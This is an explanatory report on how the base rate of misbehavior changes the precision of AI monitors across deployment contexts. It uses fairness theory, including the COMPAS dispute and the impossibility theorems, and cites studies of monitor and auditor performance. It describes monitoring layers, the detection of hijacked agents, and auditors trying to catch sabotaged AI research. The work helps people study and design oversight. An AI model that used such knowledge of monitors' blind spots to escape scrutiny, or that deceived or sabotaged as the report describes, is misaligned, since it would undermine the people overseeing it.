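# Comparing the error rates of AI misbehavior monitors across deployment contexts with different base rates

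## What a monitor's error rates measure and how the base rate changes them

AI developers monitor their models' activity to catch misbehavior, meaning deception or sabotage by the model or misuse by its user. A monitor may be a language model prompted to review transcripts, a trained classifier, or a probe, which is a small classifier that works on the numbers inside a model (its activations). Developers use monitors in many deployment contexts, each a body of traffic with its own users, tasks and permissions, such as a company's internal coding agents or its public chat service. Misbehavior is far more common in some contexts than in others. That difference alone can determine whether most of a monitor's flags are correct or almost none are, even when the monitor catches the same share of misbehavior and wrongly flags the same share of innocent cases in each context.

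A monitor's input depends on the traffic it covers. For a chat service, it may be only the conversation. For an agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, it can include every command the agent ran and the reasoning it wrote out. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system: activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Outside the company, misalignment monitoring covers all traffic in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for that model. A flag may send a case to a human reviewer, or it may affect how the model responds to a user. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. A wrong flag can therefore waste a reviewer's time or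 restrict a legitimate user's access.

### Four counts and the rates built from them

Most monitors give each case a score, and the developer picks a threshold. The monitor flags every case that scores at or above it. A "case" is whatever unit the monitor judges, such as one conversation or one agent run. Take a hypothetical context A in which 2% of cases are misbehavior, and a million cases pass through the monitor:

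| | Misbehavior | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 (true positives) | 9,800 (false positives) | 27,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 (false negatives) | 970,200 (true negatives) | 972,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of misbehavior that the monitor flags, here 18,000 out of 20,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the other 10%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags, here 9,800 out of 980,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misbehavior, here 18,000 out of 27,800, or about 65%. The base rate, written π, is the share of all cases that are misbehavior.

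TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single column of the table. If the misbehavior column shrank to a tenth of its size and the monitor still caught nine cases in ten, neither rate would change, but precision would fall considerably because it depends on both columns. Lowering the threshold moves more cases from both columns into the top row, which raises both TPR and FPR.

Doctors call TPR sensitivity and 1 minus FPR specificity, and machine-learning papers often call TPR recall. The term "false alarm rate" has two meanings. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for language models used as monitors, defines it as the FPR, but people also use it for the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision. In context A, the FPR is 1% and the share of alarms that are false is 35%.

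### From base rate to precision

Precision follows from π, TPR and FPR by counting. Out of N cases, N × π are misbehavior, and the monitor flags N × π × TPR of them. The remaining N × (1 − π) are benign, and it flags N × (1 − π) × FPR of those. Divide the right flags by the wrong ones and N drops out:

odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The first factor is the odds of misbehavior before the monitor sees the case. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which the monitor flags bad cases divided by the rate at which it flags benign ones. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, uses the probability form of the same rule, π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR), to restate test results at a chosen base rate π.

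The monitor in the table has a likelihood ratio of 90, so a flag from it multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 90 wherever it runs. Now add two more hypothetical contexts: B, where one case in a thousand is misbehavior, and C, where one in a hundred thousand is. The odds that a flag is right go from 90 to 49 in A, to 90 to 999 in B, to 90 to 99,999 in C. In counts per million cases:

| Context | Base rate | Misbehavior | Caught | Missed | False flags | Precision |
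|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| B | 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| C | 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 1 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, but the number of correct flags falls sharply, so precision falls too. About two in three flags are correct in A, one in twelve in B and one in 1,100 in C. Precision falls this much even though the table exactly satisfies equalized odds, the requirement that TPR and FPR be the same in every context.

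A flag in context C still raises the chance of misbehavior from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,100. Flagging cuts a million cases down to roughly 10,000 that might deserve a closer look, but a flag would be terrible grounds for suspending someone's account.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is not useful here. It is about 99% in all three contexts, and in C a monitor that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.999%.

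Base rates as low as C's may occur in practice. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports the company's own figures of about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal agent runs, and none at the highest severity. Even if every moderate-severity alert was correct, the system caught misbehavior at that level in less than 0.01% of runs. The alert count doesn't show how much it missed. Because false alarms can't outnumber alerts, the FPR at that level must also have been below about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the example monitor's.

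### The false-positive rate as the limiting factor

People tend to overlook the base rate when they do this arithmetic, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on AI advice, gives the standard medical example. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, then only about 7% of the women who test positive once have cancer.

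Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, was an early statement of the problem for security monitoring. Intrusion detection systems scan computer logs for signs of a break-in, much as AI monitors scan transcripts. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day, and two attempted intrusions a day that each touched about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same FPR and a TPR of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. If the FPR rose to 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

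Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a system can do far more than the detection rate does. The odds formula shows why. Raising the example monitor's TPR from 90% to 100% improves the odds by a ninth, which in context C moves precision from 0.09% to 0.1%. The FPR is in the denominator and can fall by a factor of ten or a thousand, which improves the odds by the same factor. For half of all flags to be right at a TPR of 90%, the FPR can be at most 1.8% in A, 0.09% in B and about 0.0009% in C. A developer can usually lower the FPR by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more misbehavior.

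Axelsson also worried about how false alarms would affect the person receiving them. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. He thought a security officer would learn to ignore all the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. This was conjecture, because he noted that nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

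Unflagged cases have the opposite problem, which Axelsson called the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are rare, nearly every case that raises no alarm is harmless, whatever the quality of the detector. In context C, only about one in 990,000 unflagged cases is misbehavior, but the rate across all cases is already one in 100,000 without the monitor.

### Why test results look better than deployment

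Test sets for monitors contain far more misbehavior than real traffic does, because researchers need enough bad cases to measure a TPR. Yang and colleagues built theirs from 1,505 pairs, each with one misbehaving and one benign response to the same task, so its base rate is 50%. The example monitor would have a precision of 99% on such a set. The design suits the miss and false-alarm rates they report, which do not depend on the mix. But a precision figure from such a set would overstate the monitor's precision in deployment, where misbehavior is much rarer.

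*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) corrects its own results for the base rate. The paper tests detectors of failed agent runs. Failure is a broader category than misbehavior, but the arithmetic is the same. In the test pool, 87% of the runs had failed, and precision was between 0.97 and 0.99. The best combined detector had a TPR of 63% and an FPR of 10%. At those rates, its expected precision is 0.25 where 5% of runs fail and 0.06 where 1% do.

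A monitor can rank cases well and still have low precision when misbehavior is rare. Researchers often summarize ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector of agents taken over by an attacker has an AUROC of 0.879. When attacks make up 2% of runs and the threshold is set to catch 80% of them, its precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. When attacks make up 0.1% of runs, its precision is 0.004. Precision also depends on which benign runs the test includes. With attacks at 2%, it ranged from 0.117 with only ordinary benign runs to 0.039 with only difficult ones, so a monitor's TPR and FPR may also change when the traffic changes.

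### Human auditors and a 50% prior

The same reasoning applies to human monitors. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher carried out AI safety projects, some honestly and some with the aim of reaching a false conclusion, producing ten benign and twelve sabotaged records. Twenty-five auditors then examined individual records, spending up to 90 minutes of active work on each. They had AI assistance and could rerun experiments. They were told that any given record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. At the end, they gave their own probability of sabotage, which serves as the score.

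With the threshold at 50%, the auditors flagged 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of 49 audits of benign ones, giving a TPR of 55%, an FPR of 35% and a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Of the 47 flags in the study, 30 were correct, a precision of 64%. The example monitor in context A has almost exactly the same precision, but its likelihood ratio is 90. Without the base rate, readers can't tell from precision whether a monitor is strong but used where misbehavior is rare, or weak but used where it is common.

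Shenoy and colleagues calculated from the auditors' rates that only about 1.6% of flags would be correct if 1% of research were sabotaged. In 10,000 audits, there would be about 55 true flags and 3,435 false ones. Changing the threshold hardly helps. The auditors flagged 45 sabotaged and 36 benign audits at a threshold of 30%, and 12 and 10 at 70%, but precision at 1% prevalence would not exceed 2% at either threshold. At 90%, they flagged two sabotaged audits and no benign ones, which looks like perfect precision. But with just 49 benign audits, an auditor pool with a true FPR of 5% would produce no false flags about one time in twelve, and Shenoy and colleagues decline to extrapolate from this result. The strongest AI auditors may do better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reached AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.73 on the same records, compared with 0.59 for the humans, though with so few projects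 the gap could be due to chance.

Shenoy and colleagues describe the 1.6% as an illustration, noting that a different prior, different incentives or different cases could change how auditors behave. The prior matters most directly because the auditor's score already reflects it. Suppose an auditor who reasons by Bayes' rule finds the evidence in a record evenly balanced. If told to expect sabotage half the time, the auditor scores the record 50%, which is enough to flag it, but if told to expect sabotage once in a hundred records, the auditor scores the same evidence 1%. Scores that were calibrated in the study, so that half the records scored 50% were sabotaged, would be badly wrong where sabotage is rarer unless someone adjusted them. After the adjustment, a 50% threshold would flag a different and much smaller set of records.

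## Why equal precision and equal error rates cannot both hold

The same conflict arose in a 2016 public dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. US courts use such scores to decide, for instance, whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a news organization, compared the score's error rates for Black and white defendants and concluded that it was biased, while Northpointe compared its precision for the same two groups and concluded that it was not. Researchers then proved that the two standards conflict whenever base rates differ. Their proofs concern scores and base rates in general, so they also apply to a monitor used in different deployment contexts.

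### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated anything above the "low" band (1 to 4) as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, from which the rates follow:

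| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. According to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Northpointe replied that the right test was whether a high score was equally reliable for both groups. COMPAS did well on that test, and even ProPublica's counts show similar precision for the two groups. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found a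 large imbalance in error rates at a higher cutoff too.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset contained too many reoffenders. They made up 45.1% of defendants before a correction and 36.2% after it. The correction changes precision considerably but has little effect on the FPR or the miss rate, which illustrates how the measures differ.

### Calibration, equal precision and equalized odds

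The dispute involved three criteria, and two of them sound alike.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share p of the people scored p are positive cases. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so Chouldechova uses a weaker version, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, requires the share of positives among cases above a threshold to be the same in each group.

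Calibration does not guarantee equal precision. Suppose a monitor's score is calibrated in two contexts and the developer flags everything scored 50% or more. In one context, half the flagged cases score 60% and half score 90%, so precision is 75%. In the other, nine in ten flagged cases score 60% and the rest score 90%, so precision is 63%. Precision differs because the mix of flagged scores differs, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability of misbehavior in both contexts. A monitor can also have equal precision without being calibrated. For example, it could be right about 63% of its flags in both contexts while scoring all of them 95%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) treats equal precision as an extra constraint on scores already calibrated in each group. If those scores are off by up to some amount, its method leaves a precision gap of at most twice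 that amount.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires equal TPR and equal FPR across groups. Formally, the prediction must be independent of group membership given the true label. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires only that people who merit the good outcome receive it at the same rate in each group. In lending, for example, applicants who would repay must be approved at the same rate in each group.

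Hardt and colleagues also showed how to reach equalized odds from an existing score without retraining. For each group, the developer plots the FPR and TPR that each threshold produces. Choosing randomly between thresholds for each case reaches the points in between, so each group has a region of attainable pairs. Any pair in both regions satisfies equalized odds, and the developer picks the one with the lowest expected loss. The group for which the score is less informative usually limits the choice. Such a pair always exists, because flagging nobody satisfies the criterion. A perfect predictor satisfies it too. But the method does not preserve calibration or precision.

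### Chouldechova's identity

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because one equation connects the base rate, precision, TPR and FPR. The odds that a flag is right are precision/(1 − precision), and by Bayes' rule they equal π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR. Solving for the FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In the COMPAS counts, for example, if the score had had the same precision (63%) and miss rate (28%) for white defendants as for Black defendants, then by the identity its FPR for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

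AI monitoring involves much larger differences in base rates. The odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants in ProPublica's data as for white ones. The odds of misbehavior in hypothetical context A (base rate 2%) are about 20 times those in B (0.1%). The FPRs needed for a precision of 50% at a TPR of 90%, calculated earlier, therefore differ by the same factor: 1.84% in A and 0.09% in B. A developer can equalize any two of the three measures and let the third vary:

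| Equal in A and B | Third measure in A | Third measure in B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 50%, TPR 90% | FPR 1.84% | FPR 0.09% |
| Precision 50%, FPR 0.09% | TPR 4.4% | TPR 90% |
| TPR 90%, FPR 1% | Precision 65% | Precision 8.3% |

*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) describes the trade-off in the first row in general terms, where precision and TPR can both be equalized if the FPR is allowed to differ. The second row would be perverse in practice, because the developer would have to let 96% of the misbehavior in A go undetected to give both contexts the same FPR and precision.

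The identity has one exception besides equal base rates. A monitor that raises no false alarms has an FPR of zero and a precision of 100% in every context, and its TPR can also be the same in every context, at any value, say 50%. But a larger share of unflagged cases would still be misbehavior where misbehavior is more common. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) therefore states the impossibility for a stronger requirement, that flags be equally reliable in every group and that clearances be too. This requirement is compatible with equal error rates only if base rates are equal or good cases are perfectly separated from bad.

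Better monitors narrow the gap well before they are perfect. *The impossibility of "fairness"* points out that the base rate enters these formulas only as a multiplier on an error term, so the gap shrinks as the errors do. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.001% instead of 1%, precision would be 99.9% in A and 98.9% in B, but only 47% in context C, where one case in 100,000 is misbehavior.

### The theorem for scores

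The identity concerns flags. A graded score carries more information than a flag, but *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that no scoring scheme avoids the conflict.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" uses average scores in place of the two error rates. Balance for the negative class requires benign cases to have the same average score in each group, and balance for the positive class requires the same of bad cases. The paper proves that a score can be calibrated within groups and satisfy both balance conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

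The proof is short. In a context with base rate π, let x be the average score of benign cases and y the average score of misbehavior. Among cases scored p, a share p are misbehavior, so adding up all the scores gives the number of misbehavior cases, and the average score over the whole context is π. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) identifies this consequence of calibration as the cause of the whole incompatibility. Benign cases are a share 1 − π of the total, so

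(1 − π)x + πy = π, which rearranges to x = π/(1 − π) × (1 − y)

Suppose two contexts have the same x and the same y but different base rates. Because π/(1 − π) differs between them, the equation can hold in both only if 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so every bad case scores 1 and every benign case scores 0.

If the base rates are equal, the two contexts share one equation and the contradiction disappears. Giving every case a score of π, the shared base rate, then satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help distinguish between cases. More informative scores may also satisfy the conditions, but they aren't guaranteed to exist. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if cases that look identical must get identical scores, deciding whether such scores exist is NP-complete, and so hard to compute in general.

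The theorem does not depend on poor data or on a particular algorithm. The proof holds even if the scorer has the exact probability of misbehavior for every kind of case it can distinguish, and a record of which context each case came from. It also covers a panel of human reviewers. Evidence that better separates bad cases from benign ones would help, because it moves the score toward the perfect-prediction exception.

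*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates are incompatible even with a weaker form of calibration.

### What changes when misbehavior is rare

Both outcomes were common in the COMPAS data. Misbehavior by AI systems or their users is usually rare, which makes the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates very lopsided.

Multiplying the last equation by 1 − π gives (1 − π)x = π(1 − y). The left side is the score given to benign cases, and the right side is the amount by which the scores of misbehavior cases fall short of 1, each averaged over all cases in the context. For a calibrated score, the two must be equal. When misbehavior is rare, the right side is small however badly the monitor performs, so benign cases can receive very little score in total.

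Because 1 − y is at most 1, the average benign score x cannot exceed π/(1 − π). In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) proved a slightly tighter limit: x is at most π, because the calibrated score with the largest errors is the one that gives every case the base rate. The average benign score is therefore at most 2% in A, 0.1% in B and 0.001% in C. The average misbehavior score can be anywhere from π to 1.

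Take the example monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and calibrate its verdicts in each context, so that a flagged case gets a score equal to the precision there and an unflagged case gets the share of unflagged cases that are misbehavior:

| Context | Score of a flagged case | Score of an unflagged case | Average score, misbehavior | Average score, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 0.21% | 58% | 0.85% |
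| B | 8.3% | 0.01% | 7.4% | 0.093% |
| C | 0.09% | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 0.001% |

Between A and B, the average score differs by less than one percentage point for benign cases and by about 51 points for misbehavior. The ratio between the two contexts is about the same for both, eight- or ninefold. Whether differences or ratios matter, and to whom, is a moral question. But a developer who applies one cutoff to the calibrated score will see the effect mostly in missed misbehavior. At a cutoff of 50%, this monitor would catch 90% of the misbehavior in A and none in B or C. The FPR would also fall, from 1% in A to zero in B and C.

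Pleiss and colleagues write the same relation as a straight line. They call x the generalized false-positive rate and 1 − y the generalized false-negative rate, and for a calibrated score

1 − y = (1 − π)/π × x

The slope is 49 in A, 999 in B and 99,999 in C. If a developer required benign cases to average 0.05% in both A and B, misbehavior cases would average 2.5 points below a perfect score in A and 50 points below in B. If the developer instead required misbehavior cases to average 50% in both, benign cases would average 1.02% in A and 0.05% in B. Equal benign averages therefore leave a gap of about 47.5 points between the misbehavior averages, while equal misbehavior averages leave a gap of only about one point between the benign averages. But the second option requires much stronger evidence in B, because scores for such rare events can average 50% only if the monitor separates them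 very well from everything else.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) showed, with analysis and five real datasets, that many models equalize the FPR, the miss rate and precision to within a small margin of error, even where base rates differ moderately. For rare events, such a margin can be too easy to meet. In the first row of the earlier table, A and B have identical precision and TPR, and their FPRs are 1.84% and 0.09%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, all three measures would count as equal, although benign cases in A are 20 times as likely to be flagged as those in B.

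The approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues has a similar weakness. They proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. They measured the balance conditions as ratios but the base rates by subtraction. With a tolerance of 1% in the conditions, their bound treats base rates within about 10 percentage points as nearly equal, so it puts no limit on A, B and C. The underlying equation still limits them. If a calibrated score's averages in A and B had to agree within 1% of each other for both kinds of case, the average score for misbehavior would have to be at least 99.9% in A and about 99% in B, which is close to perfect prediction.

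### Equalizing one error and randomizing scores

Because calibration generally can't hold together with both balance conditions, Pleiss and colleagues kept calibration and required only one error measure to be equal across groups: the generalized miss rate, the generalized FPR, or a weighted sum of the two. This is sometimes possible, but a second, different measure can't also be equalized unless prediction is perfect.

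Their method makes the score less accurate for the group it serves better. It replaces the score with the group's base rate for a randomly chosen share of that group's cases. The base rate is itself calibrated, so the combined scores stay calibrated, while the group's average error rises in proportion to the share replaced. The developer chooses the share that makes the two groups' average errors equal.

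The example monitor's scores for misbehavior average 41.7 points below 100% in A and 92.6 points below in B. To equalize these shortfalls, the developer would have to make the monitor worse in A. Replacing every score in A with 2% would give a shortfall of 98 points, so the developer would need to replace a randomly chosen share of (92.6 − 41.7)/(98 − 41.7), or about 90%. The monitor's output for those cases would go unused, and nothing would improve in B. The ratio between the two contexts' average scores for benign cases would also grow, from nine to twenty.

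Equalizing the benign averages instead is impossible. Benign cases average 0.85% in A, but in B even the useless calibrated score gives them an average of only 0.1%. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem with COMPAS. Matching the generalized FPR of Black defendants would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than giving everyone the base rate.

Their other two experiments went less badly. When predicting income, they could equalize the generalized miss rate for men and women, but the gap in false positives widened. When predicting heart disease among middle-aged and older adults, the method did little harm because the weighted errors were almost equal to begin with. They also proved that, given the best available scores, no other method that preserves calibration can equalize the chosen weighted error rate with fewer mistakes. They suggested that practitioners may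 do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that the most useful change for COMPAS would be more data or better features for the group it served worse.

### Separate constraints on scores and decisions

The impossibility results impose both requirements on a single output, which can be a score or a verdict. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) states the result as Theorem 1. If group membership adds no information about the truth once the output is known, and no information about the output once the truth is known, then the groups must have equal base rates, unless some value of the output leaves no uncertainty about the truth.

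But a monitor usually outputs both a score and a flag. Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the flag, with the same cutoff in every group. Theorem 1 then does not apply, because no single output has to meet both conditions. They proved that a set of flagging decisions can come from calibrated scores and a common cutoff if and only if, in every group, precision is at least the cutoff and the share of positives among unflagged cases is below the cutoff.

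The example monitor meets this condition in A and B. Its calibrated scores are 65% for flagged cases and 0.21% for unflagged cases in A, and 8.3% and 0.01% in B. A cutoff of 5% separates flagged from unflagged cases in both contexts, giving a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% in each. Precision still differs, at 65% in A and 8.3% in B.

No common cutoff works once context C is added, because a flagged case in C scores 0.09%, which is less than an *unflagged* case in A. Any cutoff low enough to flag the case in C would also flag the one in A.

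Scores with more than two values generally need adjustment before groups have equal error rates at the cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar first choose the best pair of error rates that all groups can attain. They then move some cases at random to different scores, making the smallest changes that achieve those rates and keep the scores calibrated. On the COMPAS data, with a cutoff of 54%, this removed the disparity in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found their version infeasible on the same tool because they constrained the average scores, which is stricter than requiring equal error rates at one cutoff.

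Reich and Vijaykumar's method reduces accuracy. In a simulated lending example, 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education got loans under the best unconstrained score, compared with 66.1% of those with less. The method brought both rates to 72.7% but raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. The entire increase came from equalizing these rates, not from keeping the scores calibrated.

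More informative evidence widens the range of cutoffs that give equal error rates across contexts when scores are calibrated. If the example monitor's FPR fell from 1% to 0.4% and its TPR stayed the same, a single cutoff of about 0.21% on calibrated scores would give A, B and C equal error rates. In C, the monitor would still raise more than 400 false flags for every correct one.

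## Which differences between contexts are unfair, and to whom

The impossibility results mean that, before setting any threshold, the operator (the company that runs the monitor) has to decide which gaps between contexts to try to close. After the COMPAS dispute, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists argued over the same question for racial groups. Some held that fairness means applying one standard of evidence to everyone, whatever error rates result. Others held that unequal error rates are a reason to suspect unfairness, or are unfair in themselves. They were writing about courts, banks and exams, so applying their arguments to AI monitors is an extrapolation.

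Take two hypothetical services with 100,000 conversations each, one for general chat and one for security researchers. A monitor gives every conversation one of three calibrated scores, and the operator flags any score of 10% or more:

| | General chat | Security research |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scored 0.1% | 99,000 | 80,000 |
| Conversations scored 5% | 900 | 15,000 |
| Conversations scored 20% (flagged) | 100 | 5,000 |
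| Base rate | 0.16% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 0.08% | 4.1% |
| Miss rate | 88% | 45% |

Every flagged conversation has the same 20% risk of involving misbehavior, but the monitor is about 50 times as likely to flag a benign conversation in the security service.

### One standard of evidence

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, would see nothing wrong with that gap in itself. They argue that if detaining a defendant does harm c and preventing a crime has benefit b, a judge should detain anyone whose risk is at least c/b. If society values preventing a crime at twice the harm of a detention, the threshold is 50%. As long as the harm and benefit are the same for everybody, so is the threshold. Using different thresholds for different people would detain some while releasing others who are riskier.

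A single threshold treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, alike. The FPR and precision also depend on people far from the margin, so they reflect the whole distribution of risk in a group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the example, the FPRs differ because the two contexts have different mixes of easy and hard cases. The security service has 5,000 conversations that look fairly suspicious, and general chat has 100.

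Equalizing the two FPRs would make monitoring worse. The operator could flag only about 100 of the 5,000 riskiest conversations in the security service, which would catch 20 cases of misbehavior instead of 1,000. Or it could expand flagging in general chat to all 900 conversations scored 5% and about 3,100 of those scored 0.1%. It would then flag conversations with almost no sign of misbehavior while leaving 15,000 riskier ones in the security service unflagged.

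Corbett-Davies and Goel found a milder version of this in the Broward County data on violent reoffending. They supposed that the right risk threshold for jailing a defendant was 25%. The least harmful way to equalize FPRs was then to use 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text prints these two figures in reverse, but they later call the white threshold too strict, which fits only this order.) Some white defendants would go to jail at risks too low to justify it. If violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, Black communities would suffer because the threshold for Black defendants was too lenient.

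An FPR can also fall without anyone being treated better. In these data, predictions for Black defendants were slightly more accurate than those for white defendants, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.75, despite a much higher FPR. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores for Black defendants worse by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The FPRs became equal only when the AUROC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. Adding easy cases also lowers the FPR. If the security service received a million more trivially harmless requests, its FPR would drop from 4.1% to under 0.4%, but the monitor would still flag the same 4,000 benign conversations.

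In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) makes a philosophical case against equalizing false positive rates. Long argues that a threshold reflects how much weight the decision-maker gives to each kind of error. If errors harm one group more, a different threshold for that group may be justified. But equalizing false positive rates means adjusting thresholds according to base rates, regardless of how much the errors harm the people involved.

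In Long's main example, a grader marks two class sections, and 80% of the Bs given in each are correct. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the grader gives ten Bs, two of them wrongly. Section 2 has 10 papers that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B, and the grader gives twenty Bs, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the A papers in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in Section 2. Filbert, a student who wrote one of those four papers, complains that being in Section 2 made a wrong grade four times as likely. Long replies that a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so Filbert has no reason to want a transfer. Long argues that without such a reason, there is no complaint of unfairness between the sections.

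Long also points to cases where equal FPRs would hurt the group they are meant to help. Suppose a city gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalizing FPRs would mean giving it to fewer Black defendants, because a "false positive" is now someone who gets money. Long thinks the appeal of equal FPRs comes from a different situation, in which officials know who is innocent but must still burden some of them. A fair lottery would then give each innocent person the same chance of being burdened. A monitor's operator is in roughly that position when picking conversations for random audits, but not when flagging suspicious ones.

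Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and argues that ten of eleven proposed criteria are unnecessary for fairness even when base rates are equal. In one example, each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has twelve coins labeled 75% and eight labeled 12.5%. Room B has ten labeled 60% and ten labeled 40%. If the coins land heads at their labeled rates, each room has ten heads. But Room A has an FPR of 30%, a miss rate of 10% and precision of 75%, while Room B has an FPR of 40%, a miss rate of 40% and precision of 60%. No predictor could do better, and this one ignores the rooms, yet the only one of the eleven criteria it is sure to meet is calibration within each room.

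Even on Hedden's view, violating one of the ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness, and a decision based on a fair predictor can be unfair.

### The innocent person's complaint

Long's example doesn't explain why the grader makes mistakes. In both sections, the grader gives a B to 80% of the papers that deserve one, but also to 10% of the A papers in Section 1 and 40% of those in Section 2. If the A papers in Section 2 look more like B papers, Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section, and Long is right. But if the grader marks down borderline papers from Section 2 because it is the weaker section, the same paper would have earned an A in Section 1, and Filbert has a very good reason to want to move.

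A calibrated monitor can do the same as this second grader. Contexts A and B have base rates of 2% and 0.1%. If a transcript's contents multiply the odds of misbehavior by 20, Bayes' rule gives a risk of 29% in A and 2% in B. With a threshold of 10%, the operator flags the transcript in A and ignores an identical one in B. A transcript reaches that threshold when its contents multiply the odds by about 5 in A and 111 in B. Because other people in A misbehave more often, an innocent user there is flagged for conduct that would pass in B.

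"One standard" can mean the same risk or the same conduct, and defenders of the single threshold mean the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel want risk scores to use group membership where it improves the scores. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time and men with that score more than 60% of the time, so ignoring sex overstates women's risk. Hedden considers people holding unlabeled coins, where all anyone knows is that coins in one room land heads 10% of the time and those in the other 30%. A calibrated predictor must then base its predictions on each person's room. Hedden calls this a possible dilemma, but would rather let the predictor use the room than give up calibration.

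Others take the innocent person's side more directly. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) gives conditions under which equal error rates coincide with envy-freeness, where nobody would rather receive the other group's treatment. This challenges Long's claim that an unequal FPR never gives anyone a reason to prefer another group. Di Bello and O'Neil hold the stronger view that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction.

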